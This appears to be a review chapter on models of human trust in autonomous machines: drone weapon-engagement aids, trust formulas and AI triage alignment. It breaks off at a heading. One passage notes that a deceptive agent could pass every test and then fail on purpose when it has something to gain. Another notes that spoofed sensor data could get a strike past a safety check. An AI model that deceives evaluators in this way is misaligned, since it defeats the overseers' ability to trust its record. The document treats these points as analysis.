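Hou and colleagues argue that people trust leaders who have both capability and integrity, and that machines need both too. They believe advanced machines are already more capable than people in some areas but lack anything like human integrity, and the seven attributes are meant to supply it. The division is untidy because one of the seven, performance, is mostly about capability.

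| Attribute | What it means | What the designer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The machine pursues goals that it shares with its partner | Align its behavior with the partner's aims, the law and ethics, and make its own aims clear |
| Measurability | People can observe its actions and find patterns in them | Provide indicators that help people judge its trustworthiness during use |
| Performance | It is reliable, valid, dependable and predictable | Make it work as intended, consistently, with few errors or surprises |
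| Adaptivity | It adjusts to changes in the person, the system and the surroundings | Have it monitor the situation and the person's workload, and change its help to suit |
| Communication | Information passes both ways | Get the right information to the right person at the right time, and let people respond |
| Transparency | The person can understand its reasoning and anticipate its actions | Show its status, reasons, predictions and uncertainty without clutter |
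| Security | It withstands accidents and deliberate attacks | Keep it within its rules under attack, and explain how it protects the user |

Hou (2024), in *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis*, restates the attributes as things an AI system must do, but omits measurability. Measurability is hard to state as one requirement because it combines two: users should be able to see what the machine does, and designers should consider measuring trust. In the part of the model most relevant to calibration, Hou and colleagues suggest measuring the person's trust, the machine's trustworthiness, and eventually both in real time, so that people and machines can adjust their trust in each other.

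The requirements are sensible but too general to determine a design. For example, a designer who has to make a weapons aid "reliable" needs to know how many errors are tolerable, but the model includes no thresholds.

It also doesn't rank the attributes, although they can conflict. Hou and colleagues illustrate adaptivity with an imagined car navigation system that detects that the driver is going the wrong way or too fast to stop, and brakes without asking. This would be highly adaptive, but it might startle the driver, and they say elsewhere that unexpected actions can quickly reduce trust. Transparency has drawbacks too. They cite a study by Helldin in which people trusted a system more when it showed how accurate and uncertain its sensors were, but had a heavier workload and took longer to decide. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, similarly warns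 that dashboards explaining an AI's reasoning add complexity, which can compromise human control.

The claim that a machine must have all seven attributes to be trusted is also doubtful. Pilots trust ordinary autopilots, which adapt to very little. The claim may be more plausible for the more autonomous machines that Hou and colleagues have in mind, but they don't test it.

### From six attributes to seven

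An earlier version of the model, described in *IMPACT* (Hou, 2020), had six attributes: intention, measurability, predictability, agility, communication and transparency. The later version replaced predictability with performance and agility with adaptivity, and added security.

Replacing predictability with performance improved the model. Software that always counts only half the civilians near a target is predictable. A crew that knew about the error could correct for it, but a crew that didn't know could kill people. Performance still includes predictability, but also requires the software to work as intended and make few errors. Replacing agility with adaptivity matters less because both concern coping with changed circumstances, though adaptivity places more emphasis on the state of the human partner.

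### The Authority Pathway

The decision aid is the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement. It grew out of a 2015 simulator trial with two Canadian drone crews, one of which struck a target without checking for collateral damage (harm to civilians, friendly forces or property). Participants later asked for a shared screen showing which permissions they needed and which they already had.

The aid guides a crew through ten steps between identifying a target and releasing a weapon. In outline, they are as follows.

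1. The crew confirms the target's identity and completes a checklist.
2. The pilot, who usually commands the crew, asks an outside commander called the tasking authority for permission to use force.
3. The crew plans the attack while also estimating the collateral damage, with help from the software.
4. The pilot asks the tasking authority for a second permission, to release the weapon.
5. The crew marks the target with a laser if necessary and releases the weapon.

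Someone must keep the target in view throughout. The tasking authority can refuse either request and send back the checklist with the inadequate items flagged. The software cannot give permission to launch, but it blocks a launch if the estimated damage would break the rules of engagement or the laws of armed conflict. It then offers the tasking authority an alternative, such as a non-lethal response.

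Everyone involved can see a "state board" that uses color to distinguish completed steps from unfinished ones. The surrounding display can show what the crew needs for the next step, a map of the target area, sensor images, the current rules of engagement and a summary of the crew's text messages. Each role also has its own view. For example, crew members can fill in checklists, but only the pilot's view includes the option to request permission.

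Hou and colleagues match these features to their seven attributes. The aid shows intention by displaying the next step, and measurability by giving users overlapping information to compare. It supports performance by keeping crews from firing before they have permission. It is adaptive because its steps and checklists change with the mission, for example when troops come under fire while the drone is watching someone else. Requests and replies provide two-way communication, and the board is transparent because it shows why a step has stalled.

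The check on collateral damage is a less convincing match for security. Hou and colleagues say that it protects against accidents, misuse and cyberattacks. It could prevent an accidental strike. But unless other measures protect the map and sensor data, an attacker could alter them to make a crowded street look empty, and the strike would pass the check.

It is also unclear how much the attributes shaped the aid. The idea for the state board came from the 2015 trial, years before Hou published the six-part list. Hou may already have been using the attributes informally. But the 2020 and 2021 papers each present their own list as the guide to the aid's design, although only the 2021 list includes security. The attributes may be more useful for describing a finished product than for designing one.

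### Seven experts and seventeen vehicles

The main test of the aid took place in November 2018 at Autonomous Warrior, an exercise in Australia run by a defense research partnership of five allied countries. Researchers built the aid into a larger control system called AIM, short for Allied IMPACT. (The similarity to the trust model's name is a coincidence.) *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that AIM combined 22 components from 14 organizations and let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, including six real ones in the air, at sea and on land.

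Seven military experts from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States assessed the system. In six live trials, they watched an experienced operator use it to counter smugglers, protect a military unit and respond to an attack on a base. In seven simulated trials, they took turns operating it, each handling 35 tasks in an hour.

The experts completed a trust questionnaire after their turn as operator and again at the end of the exercise. They rated AIM from 1 to 7 on reliability, dependability, predictability, availability, resilience, safety and security. Other questions covered workload, situational awareness, military usefulness and qualities of good teamwork, such as adaptability and calibrated trust.

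Most of the answers were favorable.

| Opinion | Experts who held it |
|---|---|
| AIM would be of great value in future operations | 6 of 7 |
| AIM could reduce the number of people needed | 6 of 7 |
| AIM could speed up responses to new events | 7 of 7 |
| The Authority Pathway was one of AIM's top three strengths | 4 of 7 |

On average, operators completed more than 92% of their missions and took about 100 seconds to respond to intruders. The results for trust and teamwork "varied somewhat", which Pongracic and colleagues think was because the system was immature or the experts had a limited understanding of it. One expert said that people would need to use the system more to build proficiency and trust.

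Experts were enthusiastic about the aid itself, describing it as easy to use and logical. One called it "the most trustworthy of the whole thing", and another valued that it prevents operators from accidentally firing before they have permission.

### What the exercise could not show

This is reasonable evidence that experienced people found the aid useful, but it is imprecise. Four out of seven is compatible with about 18% to 90% of similar experts ranking the aid so highly. Hou and colleagues say the exercise was too complex for researchers to assess each technology separately on measures such as trust. The trust ratings are therefore for AIM as a whole, and the evidence about the aid comes mainly from comments and debriefings.

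The exercise provides much less evidence for the model. The trust questionnaire covered security and several aspects of performance, but not intention, measurability, adaptivity, communication or transparency. Even separate ratings of all seven attributes would have been hard to interpret, because Hou and colleagues say the state board contributes to intention, performance, communication and transparency. An expert who trusted the aid because of the board could have been responding to any of those four attributes, or to having a good checklist.

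Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise assessed the model only indirectly, and they call for direct tests. In the 2024 paper, Hou writes that the same exercise validated the model and its seven dimensions, but cites no new experiment to justify this stronger claim.

The exercise also did not establish whether people's trust in the aid was calibrated. Experts judged that the aid contributed to calibrated trust, but checking this would require comparing how much people trusted the aid with how often it was right. Pongracic and colleagues list the accuracy of weapon engagements among their measures but give no figure for it.

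A hypothetical example shows why calibration matters. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 proposed strikes would be unlawful and the aid blocks nine of them. If the tasking authority independently checks the strikes the aid lets through and catches 80% of the unlawful ones, an average of 0.2 unlawful strikes per 1,000 proposals will go ahead. If the authority instead approves strikes without checking because the board is full of completed steps, the average is 1, or five times as many. The aid would be equally easy to use in both cases and might get equally good reviews.

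Researchers could find out which attributes matter by comparing versions of the aid that differ in one feature. One version might show that a step has stalled without explaining why, which would reduce transparency but leave the steps and permissions unchanged. Another might use the same checklist for every mission, which would reduce adaptivity. A control group would do the same work by radio and text chat. Crews would use the versions in random order, and the researchers would record trust, time taken and wrongful approvals.

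To measure calibration, they would also need to plant errors in the aid's damage estimates, with more errors in certain conditions, such as at night. Well-calibrated users would check night estimates more carefully and catch more of the errors. A feature that made users approve more strikes whether or not the estimates were correct would have raised trust without improving calibration.

Seven experts would be too few for this. Even if all seven used the aid both with and without a feature, the feature's effect would have to be at least about 1.3 standard deviations for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most effects on trust in earlier experiments were much smaller.

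### Later work on the model

Hou and other collaborators have since extended the model to follow trust over time. Hou describes a proposed trust management system that would estimate how much the operator trusts a robot and how much trust the robot deserves, then act when the two differ too much. A robot that arrives late might apologize, explain that it lost its GPS signal and suggest that the operator take manual control until the signal returns. Hou rules out blaming others or denying the fault as unethical ways to restore trust.

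This addresses calibration more directly than the original list, but the estimate of how much trust the robot deserves depends partly on the robot's assessment of itself. Suppose a robot with an undetected fault succeeds 60% of the time but estimates its success rate at 90%. An operator who has noticed the problem and expects 60% has the right level of trust, but the system could judge that level too low and try to raise it. In 2024, experiments with a prototype were still future work.

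*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) applied the extended model to a small airplane that can fly with or without a pilot on board. The airplane's developers had considered the seven attributes when designing its software. The researchers reviewed about 200 hours of test data from 2021 to 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers studied recordings of their own flights and estimated how much they had trusted the software at each moment, and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. In the model, people take over when their trust falls below the level they need.

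The threshold was low during taxiing and highest during landing. Pilots sometimes took over on the ground simply because the software drove more gently than they liked. In the air, their trust gradually rose as the software held its course more precisely than they could. But in tests that deliberately shook the aircraft, they accepted larger and faster movements when flying it themselves, even though they knew the software had finer control.

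These cases suggest that reliance depends on the phase of the flight, impatience and a sense of control, as well as the machine's attributes. However, the participants inferred their past trust partly from when they had switched the software off, so their estimates are not independent evidence that low trust caused them to switch it off. Wang and colleagues conclude that models based on lists of factors help to interpret behavior but cannot yet predict trust in quantitative detail.

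Hou and Dunwoody both took part in the study, so it is not an independent test of IMPACTS either. As of 2026, no outside group appears to have varied the seven attributes separately and measured their effects on trust.

### Comparison with the AAT dimensions

IMPACTS lists properties a machine should have, while the six dimensions of the AAT model describe how a person perceives the machine. The two sets only partly overlap.

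| IMPACTS attribute | Nearest AAT dimension | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Benevolent intent | IMPACTS requires behavior that serves shared goals and respects the law; AAT concerns a belief that the machine means well |
| Measurability | None | AAT does not require that people can check the machine |
| Performance | None | Lyons and colleagues assume acceptable performance |
| Adaptivity | Agentic capability, in part | A machine can act on its own without adapting to its partner |
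| Communication | Richness of communication | IMPACTS emphasizes useful, timely information; AAT emphasizes social and emotional cues |
| Transparency | Synchronized mental model | Transparency is one way to produce the sense of a shared understanding |
| Security | None | People may not notice security until it fails |
| None | Task interdependence | IMPACTS has no attribute for how much the partners need each other |
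| None | Relationship-building | IMPACTS does not require social behavior unrelated to the task |

IMPACTS is the better starting point for a designer whose main concern is safety, because the three attributes with no counterpart in AAT are the ones most directly related to whether a machine deserves trust. A test team can check directly, rather than by questionnaire, whether the Authority Pathway ever permits a launch without both permissions.

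Some of the properties still depend on the user. Hou and colleagues define predictability as meeting human expectations, so the same software could be predictable to an experienced pilot but not to a new one. Transparency likewise depends on what the person can understand under pressure. A designer can meet these requirements only by testing the machine with the people who will use it, and the AATS could be part of that testing.

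The same action can also rate well under one model and poorly under the other. If the Authority Pathway blocks a strike that a crew urgently wants, it meets the intention attribute because it upholds the law, but the crew may see it as less benevolent and therefore less of a teammate. A designer trying to maximize the AATS score might then weaken the feature that prevents unlawful killing.

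## Models that calculate trust from capability and past performance

The AAT model and IMPACTS both list attributes that affect trust, but neither calculates how much a person will trust a particular machine with a particular task. Some robotics researchers have written formulas that do. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 mathematical models of trust that researchers had tested in experiments between 2013 and 2023. Some estimate how much a person trusts a robot, while others calculate how much the robot should trust the person. A robot using the second kind to help set a table might learn that its partner often drops plates, and offer to carry them itself.

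### Trust as the chance of meeting a task's requirements

*A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a task by the capabilities it requires and an agent by the capabilities it has. Each capability is on a scale from 0 to 1, so with two capabilities, such as sensing and flying, every task or agent is a point in a square. With *n* capabilities, it is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube.

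An observer does not know the agent's true capabilities, so the model gives each one a range, from a lower bound *ℓ* to an upper bound *u*, and treats every value in the range as equally likely. If the task requires an amount *r* of a capability, the chance that the agent has enough of it is

- 1 if *r* is at or below *ℓ*
- (*u* − *r*) / (*u* − *ℓ*) if *r* is between *ℓ* and *u*
- 0 if *r* is at or above *u*.

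Trust is the product of these chances over all the capabilities, which makes it the estimated probability that the agent will succeed. Multiplying the chances assumes the capabilities are independent.

This version describes a robot's trust. For people, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual curve. If the agent's capability is *c*, the chance that it has enough is

[1 / (1 + e^(*β*(*r* − *c*)))]^*ζ*,

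averaged over all the values of *c* in the range. The researchers choose the positive numbers *β* and *ζ* to fit people's ratings. With *β* = 10 and *ζ* = 1, an agent that exceeds the requirement by 0.1 has a 73% chance, and one that falls short by 0.1 has a 27% chance.

Each range starts out as 0 to 1. When the observer sees the agent attempt a task, the ranges for all the capabilities change by the same rule:

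- After a success, *u* rises to *r* if *r* was above *u*. Otherwise *ℓ* rises to *r* if *r* was above *ℓ*.
- After a failure, *ℓ* falls to *r* if *r* was below *ℓ*. Otherwise *u* falls to *r* if *r* was below *u*.

Suppose a mountain-rescue volunteer wants to know whether a drone can search a slope with scattered trees, a task that requires 0.5 for sensing and 0.4 for flying. She sees it succeed on an open hillside (0.4 and 0.3), then fail in a dense wood (0.8 and 0.6). The table uses the simpler version of the formula.

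| Stage | Range for sensing | Range for flying | Trust for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any searches | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 |
| After the success | 0.4 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.83 × 0.86 = 0.71 |
| After the failure | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50 |

The formula gives a trust value for this slope even though the volunteer has never seen the drone search one like it. But the rule also lowered the upper bound for flying, even if the drone flew perfectly and only its camera failed. If she then needs it to search open ground in a strong wind (0.3 and 0.7), the formula gives a trust of 0. If the rule had lowered only the camera's upper bound, trust would be (1 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.3), or 0.43. Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues acknowledge in *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* (2022) that the model cannot identify which capability caused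 a failure without evidence from other tasks.

The rule also ignores how often the agent has succeeded. After one success on the open hillside, trust in the drone for that hillside is 1, and a thousand more successes do not change it. A simple alternative estimates the chance of success as (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2), where *s* and *f* are the numbers of successes and failures. This gives 0.67 after one success and 0.999 after a thousand. A designer would want a formula that distinguishes those two records when lives are at stake.

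When results conflict, first impressions have a large effect. For a single capability, if the agent succeeds at a task requiring 0.6 and then fails at one requiring 0.4, the range is 0.4 to 1, and trust for a task requiring 0.5 is 0.83. If the same two results come in the opposite order, the range is 0 to 0.6 and trust is 0.17. People may well think this way, but the evidence doesn't justify the difference in trust unless the agent itself has changed.

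### How well the formula predicts people's trust

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested the version of the model for human trust in an online experiment with 284 participants. Each participant rated how much sensing and processing four driving tasks would require of an automated car. They then watched 20- to 30-second videos of a simulated car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks. After each video, they rated how much they trusted the car to do the fourth.

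On a scale from 0 to 1, the capability model's predictions were off by 0.196 on average, or a little over one point on the seven-point scale participants used. A model by Soh and colleagues was off by 0.220, and one similar to Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo by 0.280. For comparison, someone who always guessed the middle would be off by about 0.29 if the ratings were spread evenly over the seven points.

The capability model was therefore the most accurate of the three, but it also used more information. It included each participant's own ratings of what the tasks required, while Soh's model estimated how similar the tasks were from their written descriptions. OPTIMo was designed to track trust in a robot doing one specific task. Some of the improvement may come from the extra ratings rather than the formula, and a designer who wanted the same accuracy would have to collect them too. Azevedo-Sa and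 colleagues concede that needing another subjective input could be a drawback.

Participants rated whether they believed the car would succeed, but none of them had to ride in it, so the ratings measured perceived trustworthiness more than trust.

### Letting a robot hand out the work

Ali and colleagues used the formula in the other direction, to let a robot decide whether it or its human partner should do each task. The robot multiplies its trust in each of them by the reward for success, subtracts the cost of using them, and gives the task to whichever has the higher result. They tested this only in simulations of 500 tasks each. The robot's own capabilities were known, but it had to learn the simulated person's.

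The model's estimate improved quickly. The combined distance of the two bounds from the person's true capability started at 1 and fell to a median of 0.25 after ten tasks. But Ali and colleagues warn that an early failure at an easy task could leave the range too low. The robot would then stop giving the person such tasks, so the error would never be corrected. Similarly, an operator who stops using a machine after early failures may never find out that it is more capable than it first seemed.

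The costs and rewards matter as much as the trust formula. In the simulation, success earned half the sum of a task's two requirements. Using the robot cost an eighth of that sum and using the person cost a third. When the robot was certain to fail, it therefore gave the task to the person only if its trust in the person was above

(1/3 − 1/8) / (1/2) ≈ 42%.

It would keep a task it was sure to fail rather than pass it to someone with a 40% chance of success, because failure carried no penalty. Ali and colleagues say designers should be cautious about assuming this when people could be hurt. If the penalty for failure were twice the reward for success, the other person would need only about a 14% chance of success to be given the task.

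A penalty does not help with tasks neither partner can do. Both would incur it, so the robot would still score higher and make the attempt. A safer design would let the robot decline the task or call for help. The rival method in the simulation, by Tsarouchi and colleagues, set such tasks aside, but Ali and colleagues scored each one as a failure and deducted reward for it. This scoring helps explain one of their main results. When the rival method slightly overestimated the person's capabilities and the new method started with no information about them, the new method completed fewer tasks (a median of 77%, against 79%) but earned more of the possible reward (41%, against 38%).

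### Does recent performance count for more?

Another family of models predicts trust from its own recent history. In 1992, Lee and Moray published a formula based on people running a semi-automatic pasteurization plant, in which trust depends on previous trust, on current and previous performance, and on faults. A simplified version is

trust now = *φ* × previous trust + (1 − *φ*) × latest performance.

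If *φ* is 0.7, the latest performance has a weight of 30%, the one before it 21%, and the one before that about 15%. Recent performances therefore count most, whereas the rule of Azevedo-Sa and colleagues can give more weight to the first ones.

In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) compared a time-series model of trust with ordinary regression. Eighty people searched a hidden grid for odd circles alongside an autonomous searcher. Depending on its color, the searcher reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the odd circles it had passed over. It used one of three strategies: sweeping the grid row by row, wandering at random, or going straight to each target. After each of 63 trials, participants learned the true total of odd circles and rated their trust in the searcher.

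For one group, the searchers' capability varied from trial to trial, while their strategy stayed the same for blocks of 21 trials. For the other group, strategy varied from trial to trial and capability stayed the same within each block. The regression predicted trust from the current searcher's capability alone, while the time-series model also used information from earlier trials. The table shows typical prediction errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

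| Model | Capability varied within blocks | Capability constant within blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.097 | 0.062 |
| Time series, fitted to the same group | 0.067 | 0.048 |
| Time series, fitted to the other group | 0.094 | 0.067 |

The time-series model had a lower error than the regression in both groups when the researchers fitted it to the group it was predicting. The case for it is stronger in the group whose searchers kept changing, because the regression's errors there drifted and cycled over the session, so the error on one trial helped to predict the error on the next. In the other group, capability was constant within a block, so the current searcher's capability already indicated what the last few trials had been like, and earlier trials added less information. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that their model for this group was overfitted, meaning it partly described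 chance features of the data.

The results suggest that people may give extra weight to recent experience, but the study cannot establish this because everyone in a group saw the same searchers and grids in the same order. A pattern over time could reflect that particular sequence, and the researchers attribute the strong cycles in the first group to the study's design. Testing recency would require giving different people the same successes and failures in different orders. The models also transferred poorly between the groups. The one fitted to the first group did worse than plain regression on the second, and the one fitted to the second group barely beat regression on the first.

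The small errors in the table also appear to be for predictions of each group's average rating. The uncertainty in the regression's estimates suggests that individual ratings differed from its predictions by about 0.3 on the same scale. Capability explained only about a fifth of the variation in individual ratings. A designer would need much more accurate predictions to make a machine respond to one operator's trust.

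### A model in which trust lags behind performance

In *Human Autonomy Teaming: Proposition of a New Model of Trust*, Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024) borrow the concept of hysteresis from magnetism. Iron in a magnetic field keeps some of its magnetization when the field weakens, so its state depends on its past as well as on the current field.

In the model, a person compares what the machine does with what they expected. Trust tends to rise when the machine meets expectations and to fall when it does not, and it falls faster than it recovers. It levels off at either calibrated trust or distrust, and the longer it has stayed at one of these levels, the harder it is to change.

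Suppose an operator stops trusting a machine when its success rate falls to 70% and trusts it again only when the rate rises to 90%. When the rate is 80%, an operator who remembers a good period still trusts the machine, but one who remembers a bad period does not trust the same machine.

Unrein and colleagues did not test the model or give equations for it. They cite a 2013 study by Desai and colleagues in which errors at the start of an interaction damaged trust more than errors after long use. This result fits the idea of inertia, but other models could explain it too.

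An experiment could distinguish hysteresis from an ordinary lag. Two groups would work with a machine whose success rate falls to 80% for one group and rises to 80% for the other, then stays there. Under the simplified time-series formula with *φ* at 0.7, the gap in trust between the groups shrinks by 30% with every trial, so less than 3% of it remains after ten. If trust shows hysteresis, the gap should last much longer. The researchers could also vary how long the machine performs perfectly. The formula predicts almost the same trust after 20 perfect trials as after 100, while the hysteresis model predicts that the longer run makes trust harder to reduce.

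The model's upper level needs a better name than calibrated trust, because trust that stays the same while a machine deteriorates is no longer calibrated. This is the most dangerous part of the cycle. Unrein and colleagues recognize that inertia can keep people from reassessing a machine correctly, but they leave overtrust for future work.

### From trust in each member to trust in the team

All of these models concern one person and one agent at a time. *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025) addresses teams, with a rating scale and a model that relates trust in a human-agent team to trust in its members.

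The right function depends on how the team divides its work. Suppose a person thinks one drone has a 90% chance of success and another has a 50% chance, and that their failures are independent. If the mission needs both drones, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. If either is enough, it is 1 − (0.1 × 0.5), or 95%. A person who uses the average, 70%, will trust the team too much when every member has to succeed and too little when one success is enough.

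People's trust in one member can also affect their trust in another. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarizes a study by Chung and Yang of how people judge one agent in the presence of another. Some participants showed assimilation, in which the two judgments move closer together. Fewer showed contrast, the opposite effect, and the rest showed no bias. A reliable drone might therefore lose an operator's trust because it flies beside a faulty one, and improving the reliable drone would not prevent this.

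Trust also varies between the people in a team. In an experiment by Chung and colleagues, 30 teams of two people and two agents moved blocks. Each agent was reliable either 100% or 50% of the time. People in teams that finished faster trusted their team more, and the two people's trust ratings were closer together. It is unclear which caused which, since finishing quickly would probably make both people more trusting.

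Some models include what people learn from one another. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes one by Guo and colleagues that combines direct and indirect experience of a robot. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, simulated teams whose members took turns using automation and talked about it. The members' trust did not converge over time, which the researchers say matches data from human participants. For long missions such as deep-space flights, they suggest structured debriefings or a shared display of how the automation has performed.

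### What a formula can tell a designer

Unlike the lists of attributes, the capability model gives a designer a number that a test team can check. In the rescue drone example, the volunteer's trust for the slope with scattered trees was 0.50. If trials showed that the drone finds people on such slopes only 30% of the time, her trust would be too high by 0.20. The model can also help the designer find the likely source of the error. If the volunteer's range for sensing is too high, the designer could show her the drone's record among trees.

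Using such a model during a mission requires up-to-date information about the person. Operators can't fill in a questionnaire every minute, and *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* notes that even repeated surveys miss people's reactions to sudden events. Some researchers are trying physiological signals instead. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) built a model from 2,304 observations from only 12 people.

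The formulas also require a record of whether the machine succeeded. Participants in the grid search saw the true total after every trial, but a rescue drone that misses a walker sends back the same report as one that has searched an empty wood. If the volunteer counts both as successes, her calculated trust will rise even when the drone has missed someone.

Intent is harder to include. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues say that integrity or benevolence could be capabilities in their model, but they tested only sensing and processing. Their rule assumes that an agent that succeeds at a demanding task will probably succeed at easier ones. This is reasonable for eyesight, but a deceptive agent might pass every test and then fail on purpose when it had something to gain, so its record would be poor evidence of its future behavior. People seem to care about integrity in machines. In another study by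 Chung and Yang, also summarized by Purdue University, leaders of mixed teams lost trust in agents with low ability or low integrity, and reacted more strongly to low integrity. Vinanzi and colleagues argue that models meant to predict or influence people must include reciprocity, trust repair and social signals as well as performance.

The formula can handle a new combination of sensing and flying, but not a task that requires a capability the designer left out. If the slope lies in a deep valley, for example, the drone also needs to keep its radio link. A model with only two capabilities would still give a trust of 0.50, because leaving a capability out has the same effect as assuming that the machine has enough of it. Adding radio as a third capability, with a requirement of 0.5 and no evidence either way, would halve the trust to 0.25.

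## Medical triage: delegating to a machine that shares the medic's priorities

Capability models need a record of successes and failures, but people don't always agree on what counts as success. In triage, two experienced medics may disagree about which casualties to treat first, with no agreed way to settle who is right. A medic might still trust a machine because it makes the choices the medic would have made.

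In the Moment (ITM), a research program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), tests the hypothesis that people will delegate difficult decisions more readily to an AI whose priorities match their own. DARPA (2022) planned three and a half years of work, beginning with triage in small units and moving on to mass casualties. Agreement in values is related to perceived benevolence in the AAT model, but a machine can rank patients as a medic would without seeming to care about the medic.

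### Measuring a medic's priorities

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one ITM team measures medics' priorities. Medics work through short scenarios called probes, each built around a single attribute. In one probe, they might choose between treating several moderately injured patients and one severely injured patient. Medics who choose the larger group score high for saving the most lives. Another attribute, quality of life, is a preference for patients who are likely to recover good everyday function.

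A medic who usually saves the greater number may sometimes make an exception, so the team represents each attribute as a distribution of scores. It then compares the medic's distribution *P* with the AI's distribution *Q* using a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *M* is the average of the two distributions, the divergence is

½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*).

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In a simplified example, a medic chooses the larger group in 80% of probes. An AI that chooses it in 70% has a divergence from the medic of about 0.01, and one that chooses it in 20% has a divergence of about 0.28.

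The medic and the AI can have similar distributions and still disagree about a particular patient. If each chooses the larger group half the time, their divergence is 0 even if they make opposite choices in every probe.

The profiles also rest on few answers. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 probes per scenario, but they used about 12 per attribute in one experiment and cut each scenario to six in the next. They smoothed these answers into a distribution, so part of its shape comes from the smoothing. The probes do seem to reflect how people make triage decisions, however. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report that probe scores predicted whom people treated and evacuated in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise.

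### Building the priorities into an AI

One method is to tell a large language model which priorities to follow. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduces a set of triage scenarios for testing this, with answers labeled as high or low on attributes such as fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (how far patients deserve care because of their conduct). In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, the thief more seriously. The unmodified model treats the thief first, but with moral desert set high, it treats the other person first, citing that person's greater "moral merit".

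*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) separates the judgment into two steps. The language model scores every option on every attribute, and a simple calculation then picks the option closest to the target profile. Suppose a medic's profile is 0.9 for merit and 0.3 for risk aversion. An option that scores 0.8 and 0.5 is √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22 away, so it is chosen over one that scores 0.2 and 0.3, which is 0.70 away. The same scores can serve all 117,649 profiles that six attributes with seven levels each allow. But a mistaken score could lead the AI to pick the wrong option for many users at once.

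Cohn and colleagues also describe a system that retrieves earlier triage decisions involving similar injuries and a similar decision-maker, then adapts them to the new patient.

### The British trials of October 2025

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used ITM's equipment and methods in trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* lists four attributes:

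- *merit*, such as whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first
- *quality of life*, meaning the patient's potential quality of life
- *quantity of life*, which Dstl does not define but which may correspond to the number of lives saved
- *affiliation*, such as whether to favor someone from a similar military background when the injuries are comparable.

Researchers measured participants' priorities in simulated mass-casualty events, first in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. An AI played a lead medic whose priorities either matched or clashed with the participant's. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

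Hiding the AI's identity separated the effect of shared priorities from the effect of the AI label. This was useful because Georganta and Ulfert had found that people felt less affective trust in a colleague described as an AI. But the trials can't show whether medics would delegate to something they knew was a machine, as they would know in real use. Comparing only matched and mismatched medics also can't show whether agreement increased delegation or disagreement reduced it. Either could explain a result where, for example, 70% of participants delegated to the matched medic and 40% to the mismatched one.

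As of December 2026, Dstl appears to have published neither the number of participants nor how often they delegated.

### American results

The most relevant American figures come from McVay and colleagues, who recruited 75 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and reported results for 64. They measured merit, affiliation, concern for personal safety, and whether medics preferred to search for more casualties or stay with the ones they had. Participants then rated AIs chosen to be as similar to or as different from them as possible, along with a baseline AI not aligned with anyone.

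Alignment correlated with trust at .22 when the AI matched people on one attribute and at .23 when it matched them on several. Alignment therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. The correlation would probably be lower among AIs that differed less, since the researchers deliberately chose extremes.

When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This shows a strong preference, but it isn't a delegation rate in the usual sense, because a medic who would rather have decided personally still had to pick one of the two.

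Earlier ITM studies gave mixed results. In an experiment by Cohn and colleagues with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust, though a study of that size could easily miss a weak relationship. After the team revised the scenarios, alignment predicted trust and delegation for saving the most lives but not for quality of life. The team then rescored the same data with a new method, based on how a larger group had answered the probes, and alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but the team developed it because the first results were disappointing, so the quality-of-life finding needs to be tested on a fresh sample, which the British trials could supply.

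*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 263 people with no medical training. Participants made triage choices and then saw an artificial decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in similar cases. Among those who could click a button for an explanation, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the choices matched.

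Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI, but their own estimates suggest the opposite. Showing an explanation rather than none multiplied the odds of higher trust by about 1.5 when people disagreed with the AI and by only 1.1 when they agreed. None of the reported effects of explanations was statistically significant, so the study doesn't settle whether a good explanation can make up for different priorities.

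### A robot that learns its partner's values

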